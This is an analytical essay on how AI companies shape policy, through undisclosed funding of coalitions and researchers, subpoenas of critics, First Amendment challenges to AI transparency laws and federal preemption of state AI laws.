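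One partial safeguard is to have many funders. A think tank that worked with Anthropic on election safeguards told The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, that no single funder supplied more than 10% of its revenue (*AI Claims Political Neutrality*). Such a group can survive losing any one donor, though donors who share the same views could still sway its work toward them.

### A coalition that left out its sponsor

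In 2026 several news sites accused OpenAI of secretly paying nonprofits. *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* (Wilkins) draws on a San Francisco Standard report about the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety groups to endorse a set of policies without telling them that OpenAI was behind the coalition. Despite what its headline suggests, the article gives no example of a group that OpenAI paid for research.

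Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which draws on the same report, adds that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that the coalition's website did not mention the company either. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out.

The sponsorship was nevertheless on the public record. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, had announced with OpenAI on 9 January that both supported the California ballot measure the coalition was formed to promote. In a state filing two weeks later, OpenAI (2026) gave the coalition's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people who receive an email about child safety would search state filings before replying. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing,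 or disguising a sponsored campaign as a popular one. The coalition's outreach, as the Standard described it, did not meet these expectations.

OpenAI has also used the courts to find out who funds its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home. OpenAI demanded, among other things, his private messages with California legislators. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received a demand for information about its funders.

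Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed an amicus brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode and the Midas Project both said that he did not fund them. The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask Encode about Musk's money, but a weaker reason to ask for messages to legislators about a safety bill. Small nonprofits also have to spend time and money on lawyers to respond to subpoenas, even when they have nothing to hide, which may discourage others from criticising a rich company.

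### Counting industry ties among researchers

Several studies have counted researchers' ties to technology companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg looked at where researchers who published on language AI worked. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reviewed articles on the ethics and effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied social media research, where academics also depend on companies for data.

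| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding named in the paper | 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language AI, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media | An author's recent funding from, work for or work with one of four companies | 49% |
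| Abdalla and Abdalla | AI ethics articles in two journals | An author with financial ties to Big Tech | 59% |

The shares differ mostly because the studies use different definitions. Bosten and Kleinberg count a paper by Google employees as having a conflict of interest even when it openly names Google as their employer. They found such affiliations on more than a third of papers in 2024. The figure from Gnewuch and Ruas is a lower bound, because some authors do not acknowledge their funders. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 2% of papers with no declared funding. Companies may pick stronger researchers or give them more computing power, so the gap does not prove that industry funding itself leads to more citations.

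The best evidence on concealed ties comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who searched public records for each author's links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X within the periods covered by the journals' own rules. They found ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Of the editors who handled the papers, 34% had a tie, compared with 21% of the authors. The team also checked some editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies had funded them, so the true figures are probably higher.

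Industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. A company would rather have scientists study its users' mistakes than its own design choices. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show money caused the difference. Another possible explanation is that companies share data more readily for one topic than the other.

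### Evidence as a reason to wait

Research also affects AI policy through debates over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold much of the relevant information, and no data exist on an unprecedented kind of accident until one happens.

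Casper and colleagues think the case for waiting for more evidence depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information at a fairly low cost.

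Casper and colleagues' main example of the other side is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. Five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The article later gained a note that some affiliations were unlisted, but the note did not identify them. Readers deserved to know about these affiliations, though an undisclosed job does not make an argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also set a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter against a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. The two do sound alike, but a request for evidence from someone who turned out to be right would sound like them too.

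Defenders of evidence-based policy have several replies. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard only where a policy is "highly committal", and they supported incident reporting and monitoring in the same article. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor argue elsewhere that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are a poor basis for law because there are no past data to base them on. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules to wait until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. In 2025 most of the original group wrote in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had recommended.

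California shows how far the two sides can agree in practice. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on evidence, he asked a group of experts for advice. Two of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote the *Science* article. The group's 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 adopted much of this. Anthropic later hired Cuéllar as its chief global affairs officer. Nothing in the order of events suggests that the job influenced the report, but critics of the revolving door watch for such moves.

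A demand for more evidence is most suspicious when a company uses it to oppose a rule meant to collect evidence. It is more reasonable as an objection to a ban, although a government that always waits for proof will sometimes act too late.

### What disclosure reveals, and what it would take to show influence

American think tanks have to disclose little about their funding. Most are charities, which report large donors to the tax authority but do not have to name them publicly. Witnesses before House of Representatives committees must declare relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not donations from American companies. Scientific journals require more disclosure, with authors declaring interests from the past three years at *Nature* and five at *Science*, though the journals rely on authors to do so. Bosten and Kleinberg found in 2025 that the main association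 for research on language AI did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and they proposed adding a checkbox to the submission form.

A good disclosure explains how a paper's authors could gain from it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a RAND paper, states that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, and lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Readers can then be more cautious about those recommendations without trusting the rest of the paper less.

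Disclosure alone would not show that money changed a conclusion. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, much as Ash and colleagues compared judges before and after Manne's course. A funder with far more applicants than grants could allow a better test by choosing at random among the proposals it ranks about equally. OpenAI, for example, received more than 400 applications for 14 grants. If the applicants who won the draw later became more favorable to the company than those who lost, the money would be the likely reason.

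Internal documents would be more direct evidence of funders' influence, such as a draft that a funder had rewritten or a record that it had cut a grant after an unwelcome finding. Researchers got such documents from the tobacco industry only after decades of lawsuits. Developers could publish their grant agreements now, which would at least show whether a funder may read a report before publication or block it.

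## Free-speech law as a limit on regulation

An American law that ordered a developer to publish its grant agreements might raise a legal question that voluntary publication does not. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from restricting speech, and courts also apply it to laws that compel speech. Since the 1970s, companies have used this protection to defeat a widening range of economic rules. When the Supreme Court strikes down a rule on First Amendment grounds, no legislature can restore it by majority vote.

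### From drug prices to social media feeds

Before 1976 the Supreme Court gave ordinary advertising no constitutional protection. That changed with *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council*, in which consumers challenged a state ban on advertising prescription drug prices because they bore its cost. In Richmond, 40 tablets of the same antibiotic cost from $2.59 to $6.00, depending on the pharmacy. The Court reasoned that buyers may need prices at least as much as political news, and it gave some protection to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale.

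*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) gave companies full protection for political speech, which is stronger than the protection for advertising. Massachusetts had made it a crime for companies to spend money on most referendums, and two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. Lewis Powell, who had urged business to use the courts in his 1971 memorandum, wrote the opinion for a five-to-four majority. He reasoned that an argument is just as useful to voters when it comes from a corporation as when it comes from an individual.

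Powell also wrote *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which set the test for limits on commercial speech. New York's utility regulator had forbidden electricity companies to promote the use of electricity. The Court asked four questions:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the state may ban it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
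3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary?

New York's ban failed at the fourth question because it also stopped advertisements for devices that would have saved energy. Lawyers call this test intermediate scrutiny. Ordinary economic rules need only a rational basis, which is much easier to show. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that it has tailored the law narrowly to serve it.

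*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) addressed when a state may require businesses to disclose information. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts, so a state may require factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to the state's purpose and are not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this test.

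In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court extended free-speech protection to data. Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing, while letting researchers obtain them. By six votes to three, the justices treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down the law because it singled out marketers. An AI developer could cite the case to challenge limits on which data it may use for training.

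*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression. She left open whether that holds for a feed based only on what users click on. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether owners who let an AI tool make these choices are still expressing anything.

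### Who wins First Amendment cases

In *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015), the law professor John Coates counted who benefited from First Amendment challenges in the Supreme Court and the appeals courts. By then, businesses and trade groups, rather than individuals or other organisations, benefited from nearly half of them, and their share was rising. Coates dates the shift to the years after *Virginia Pharmacy*, *Bellotti* and *Central Hudson*, and attributes much of it to Justice Powell. He regards many of these cases as wasteful because companies spend money on changing the law in their favour that they could have spent on better products. He also observes that the United States became the world's leading economy long before its companies had such speech rights.

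The count is good evidence of who uses the First Amendment but weaker evidence of who gains from it. A pharmacy that wins the right to advertise a low price also helps its customers. The business share could also rise because legislatures pass more rules about what companies may say, or because individuals bring fewer cases. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require showing, ruling by ruling, that the public lost.

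### When a required disclosure stops being a plain fact

Companies now contest both halves of *Zauderer*'s phrase "factual and uncontroversial". In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to tell clients about services the state offered, including abortion, which the majority considered a controversial subject. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) traces the ruling's effects in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 2019 that court upheld a local warning about radiation from mobile phones. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

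In 2024 the Ninth Circuit went further in two cases. California had required social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and online services to report the risks their products pose to children. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny and blocked both requirements.

The most important ruling for AI came on 9 November 2026, when a court blocked California from enforcing two climate disclosure laws. The US Chamber of Commerce and several farming and business groups had sued over the laws, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). One law requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires those with more than $500 million to report how climate change threatens their business.

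In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided three-judge panel applied different levels of scrutiny to different kinds of required statements. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a company's figures for its own emissions, and for the energy it buys, counted as commercial speech because they are facts about its own operations that matter to investors. The requirement to report them passed intermediate scrutiny. Figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions did not count as commercial speech, because they depend on what other firms do. Reports on climate risk did not count either. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the judges objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm, and then judge how climate change should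 affect their strategy. That objection also matters to AI safety laws. The requirements covering suppliers' and customers' emissions and climate risk both failed strict scrutiny. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further appeals.

### xAI's suit over training data

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, whether any of it is copyrighted and whether it includes personal information. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law is too vague, that it compels speech, and that it discriminates against a viewpoint because legislators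 wanted to root out certain kinds of bias.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, he found that the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony and appears nowhere in the statute. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare the models on sale. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to tell whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

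xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that the law remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the company has not identified one specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

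A broad win for xAI would affect laws well beyond those on training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that could fall with AB 2013. In an amicus brief for California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the training summary to a list of ingredients and urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. The group's lawyer expects California to win. *Sanchez*, decided nine days before the hearing, makes that more likely, because a training summary also consists of facts about a company's own operations. But the judges in *Sanchez* left open whether *Zauderer* applies, so even if xAI loses its appeal, later companies could still invoke a demanding test against such laws.

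### A law that makes developers publish a safety plan

Suppose a western state requires each frontier developer to publish a safety plan in three parts. The developer must report the tests it ran on a model and their results, describe its safety procedures, and estimate the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, with reasons why that chance is acceptable. If a developer sues, the judges will first have to decide whether each part is commercial speech. The recent Ninth Circuit cases suggest how they might answer.

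| Part of the plan | Closest Ninth Circuit precedent | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and results | A company's own emissions (2026) | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* | Stands |
| Procedures already adopted | Existing content moderation policies, which judges suggested a state could make companies disclose (2024) | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* | Stands |
| Chance of catastrophe, and why it is acceptable | Climate risk reports (2026) and reports on risks to children (2024) | Strict scrutiny | Falls |

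If the court applies *Central Hudson* to the tests and procedures, the first question is easy for the state, because selling an AI model is lawful and the state wants accurate statements. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a substantial interest. The third question is harder, because the state has to show that publication makes disasters less likely. California could point to studies in which compulsory reporting cut companies' emissions by 7% to 8%, but nobody has similar figures for safety plans, because the laws are new and there has been no series of AI catastrophes to count. The state would do better to rely on another interest, giving customers accurate information, which publication advances directly.

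On the fourth question, the developer would propose a narrower requirement, such as a confidential report to an agency. It would also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but SB 53 lets developers redact these, unlike AB 2013 (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The state would probably win on this question too. Under *Zauderer*, it would need little argument if the judges saw the test results as uncontroversial.

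To defend requiring an estimate of catastrophic risk, the state would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Sanchez* the judges thought California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead, and developers can point out that several of them published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The state's purpose is the same in all three parts of the plan, so its chances depend mostly on whether judges see a statement as a fact about a product or as an opinion about the future.

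The state can fairly reply that a developer's risk estimate concerns its own product, whereas a climate risk report requires guessing what legislators and activists will do. Judges might accept this argument for an estimate based closely on test results. They are less likely to accept it for the claim that a remaining risk is "acceptable", which is a value judgment however good the tests are.

The judges in *Sanchez* suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. By the same reasoning, a state might be free to ban the release of a dangerous model even if it may not demand a risk estimate. Casper and colleagues recommended starting with rules that produce information, but some of those rules are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an outright ban, unless releasing a model is itself speech.

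### Whether model output is speech

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in a wrongful death case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product. The company replied that its output was speech and that users had a right to receive it. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the company assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech because, in her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

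In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, though people often cite the case as deciding that it is not. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

A Minnesota law in force since August 2026 bans tools that turn pictures of real people into realistic nudes. Each violation can cost $500,000. xAI, whose Grok Imagine makes images, sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much of it. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department filed in support of the company. The trial judge turned xAI down on 4 September, mainly because it had waited nearly three months after the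 law was signed to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed.

On 2 October the federal appeals court in St Louis put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. xAI says Grok has rigorous protections against making such images, and it has sued users who it says got around them. The order is a temporary victory for xAI, but it does not settle whether an AI-generated image is the company's speech, the user's or nobody's.

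### Censorship and economic regulation

People who want strong protection for code and model output point out that without it, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor or explain how contraception works. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over limits on the export of encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for a trained model's billions of numerical settings, which nobody reads. But users do read the model's output, and *Virginia Pharmacy* rested on the rights of listeners, so a court could protect that output without deciding that a machine can speak.

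Critics of the company can also make this argument. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is scornful of both Musk and nudifying apps but still finds Minnesota's law badly tailored. AI companies also face officials who want to punish them. A federal judge blocked the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend's *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) calls that attempt overbroad and retaliatory.

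Critics of the doctrine reply that almost all business involves speech. Companies write labels, contracts, instructions and financial reports, so a lawyer can describe a rule about any of them as a rule about speech. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Central Hudson*, compared the majority's approach to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar comparison in *Sorrell*. In a 2018 case about union fees, Justice Elena Kagan accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment" against economic policy.

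The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, takes a position between the two. In its amicus brief, set out in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for a relaxed test when a law makes companies give accurate information about their products. That fits the reasoning of the 1976 ruling. If the Constitution protects advertising because buyers need information, it is strange to use the same protection to keep information from them. The approach works less well when a legislature calls a disputed opinion a fact and orders companies to publish it. The Ninth Circuit has been blocking rules of that kind, in some cases rightly.

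### Choosing the case and the court

The law professor Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) why frequent litigants have an advantage. Someone who goes to court once wants to win that case, but a company that is often in court can settle the cases likely to produce bad precedents and fight the promising ones to the end. Whatever the reasons for it, the Character.AI settlement ended a case about a child's death before an appeal could produce a binding ruling that chatbot output is not speech.

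For an AI developer seeking a precedent against regulation, the best law to challenge is often one that few AI companies care about. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a court defeat for a badly drafted statute can make better statutes harder to defend. Lawyers now cite the 2018 case, which concerned abortion, in disputes over weedkiller. Business legal groups invest in such cases well before their own industries need the precedents. Washington Legal Foundation (2025) backed the challenge to the climate laws with a brief arguing that they force companies to repeat the state's views on climate change or explain why they disagree. An AI developer can use the resulting precedent without having funded the litigation.

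Companies have less choice of court when they challenge a state law than when they challenge a federal rule. xAI challenged California's law in California and Minnesota's in Minnesota, where the officials who enforce them work. But once several states have passed similar laws, a company can choose which to challenge first. California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal circuits, and if their appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up the issue. A company can often challenge a federal rule wherever it can find a local co-plaintiff. The cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, based in North Carolina, joined Texas retailers to challenge graphic warnings on cigarette packets in a Texas court. It won, but the appeals court, one of the country's most conservative, upheld the warnings under *Zauderer* in 2024.

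A defeat in court binds the whole industry, including companies that stayed out of the case. Panels of the Ninth Circuit normally follow the court's earlier published rulings, so xAI is now bound by the points the business groups lost in *Sanchez* as well as those they won. If xAI loses on broad grounds, SB 53 will be harder for every developer to challenge. Winning can also create legal problems. A company that persuades a court that a chatbot's words are the company's own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility when those words defame somebody, or to claim the immunity that Section 230, a 1996 law, gives online services for what other people post.

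Opponents of the companies also choose test cases. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* describes lawsuits that the group helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google over psychological harm, in the hope of setting precedents on product liability and the First Amendment. Bereaved parents make sympathetic plaintiffs, but they also have good reasons to settle, and a settlement sets no precedent.

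### What has limited the strategy

*Moody* made it harder for a company to get a whole law struck down. The company must now address the law's full range of uses and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. It is easier to challenge the law only as it applies to the company itself, but then the rule stays in place for everyone else. A strong government interest can also defeat a free-speech challenge. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, citing the risk to users' data.

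Legislatures can adapt as well. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the state's view of a disputed issue. A state can follow that advice and still get most of the information it wants. Legislatures can also replace a law before courts finish reviewing it. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), Colorado repealed and replaced its AI law in May 2026, with compliance due from January 2027, so any challenge now has to start from the new text.

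Lawsuits are slow, and which side the delay helps depends on whether the law applies in the meantime. California's climate risk law has been on hold since November 2025, so companies have had a year without it. AB 2013 has stayed in force, and OpenAI and xAI have posted summaries that describe their data in broad groups. The longer companies comply without obvious damage, the harder it is to argue that the burden is intolerable. Wilf-Townsend thinks delay has helped developers in copyright cases, because judges hesitate to rule against an industry that has since attracted enormous investment. Across AI litigation, though, he thinks nobody can tell in advance whom delay will favour.

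American free-speech law also doesn't limit regulation in other countries. The EU AI Act requires a summary of training data too, so a company that sells in both the United States and the EU will have to disclose similar information however the Ninth Circuit rules in xAI's case.

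## Federal laws that override state laws

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and lawyers call the resulting override preemption. Congress can preempt a whole field of state laws in one sentence, even if every one of them is constitutional, whereas a court has to examine a state law before striking it down on free-speech grounds.

### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

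Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 30 days. If that rule were a floor, California could keep its stricter 15-day deadline, and the federal rule would change the deadline only in states with slower ones or none. If it were a ceiling, it would override California's deadline, and developers everywhere would have 30 days. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can set higher ones, and many do.

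A federal law can set a ceiling on how strictly states regulate, as happened with unsolicited email. In 2003 California passed a law that banned most of it and let recipients claim $1,000 per message. Before the law took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such email until the recipient opts out. The federal act, which is still in force, overrode most of California's law.

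Most overriding statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that survive, such as ordinary fraud and contract law. Some have an expiry date, or sunset, after which states regain their powers unless Congress renews the override. Even if a statute does not mention state law, judges may find that a state rule conflicts with it. A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it. A president's order to officials cannot override state law by itself.

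### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, thought this would discourage moderation. They wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also bars liability under any inconsistent state law.

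*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) first made clear how much state law the section displaced. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted an advertisement for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisement gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it and was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL should be liable for posts it had been told about and failed to remove promptly, much as a bookshop can be liable for a book it knows to be defamatory. The federal appeals court in Richmond disagreed, reasoning that such a rule would lead a service with millions of users to delete whatever anyone complained about.

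Other appeals courts followed *Zeran*, and a sentence meant to protect moderation became a broad immunity. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that the text supports a narrower reading. Section 230 has always exempted federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and some courts have refused immunity to services that help create unlawful content. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided a case about recommendation algorithms without interpreting Section 230.

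Section 230 has no expiry date, so its critics need Congress to pass a new law, and they disagree about what that law should do. Many Republicans think online services remove too much content, while many Democrats think they remove too little. Large companies have also grown under the immunity and would fight to keep it. By Levinson and Sachs's standard this looks like entrenchment, though the section may have survived partly because of real support. It is a weaker example of capture because, although AOL asked for the broad reading in court, Congress had its own reasons for passing the law, and users who want to post freely benefit too.

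### The 2004 rule for national banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. In 1999, states began passing laws against predatory mortgage lending, which limited fees and penalties on expensive home loans. In January 2004, the OCC declared national banks exempt from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending. Its own narrower replacement rules banned deceptive practices and loans based mainly on the home's value, without regard to whether the borrower could repay.

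The OCC had an interest in exempting national banks from state law because it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. Banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and the exemption made the national charter more attractive. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that national banks' mortgage subsidiaries were also exempt from state supervision.

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, 2017) measured the rule's effects. The rule could matter only where a state had a predatory lending law to override and national banks had a large share of the market, so the paper compared counties that differed in both respects. It estimated that the rule raised annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006. As a result, house prices grew about 3.3% a year faster, and employment in local businesses such as shops and restaurants rose by 2.2%. Lending, house prices and employment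 then fell sharply in the same places, where borrowers missed fewer payments during the boom and more during the bust.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks used prepayment penalties more after the rule. Competitors still bound by state law responded with other risky features that those laws did not restrict. Lei Ding, Carolina Reid and colleagues (2012) found that default risk rose for some kinds of loans from the exempted lenders, relative to loans from lenders that still had to follow state law. These findings are good evidence that overriding state law changed what banks did, and that some of the damage appeared only years later. They do not show that the rule caused the national foreclosure crisis, since lenders outside the OCC's supervision made most subprime loans.

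After the crash, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed the protection for subsidiaries. It also limited when federal law overrides a state consumer finance law, chiefly to cases where the state law "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers. But in 2011 the OCC reissued its rule with most of the list of overridden state laws intact. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), a dispute over interest on money that borrowers set aside for taxes and insurance, the Supreme Court was still explaining how judges should apply the 2010 test. An agency had made the rule without a vote in Congress, and Congress undid part of it only after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

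### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. According to *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary (Bullock, 2026), the bill offered essentially no federal protections in exchange.

Developers disagreed about the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI laws, and Andreessen Horowitz supported federal preemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium too blunt in a *New York Times* article and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed the moratorium. According to its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, so did 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators. Colorado's Democratic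 governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their provisions have to concern spending or revenue. The Senate version therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which gave states another reason to object. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitation, negotiated a five-year compromise and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because senators who had supported the idea voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear it would fail.

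House Republican leaders tried again that November. With President Trump's public support, they considered adding an override to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Congress passed the bill without the override.

### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

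On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, responding that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right, and the order's practical effect depended on lawsuits, funding restrictions and states' willingness to back down.

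The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to LexBlog. Its first visible target was a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued over the law on 9 April, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

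The Justice Department (2026) claimed that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law overrides it. The department said the law made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting programmes that promote diversity. Even a complete victory on the equal protection claim would not affect California's SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

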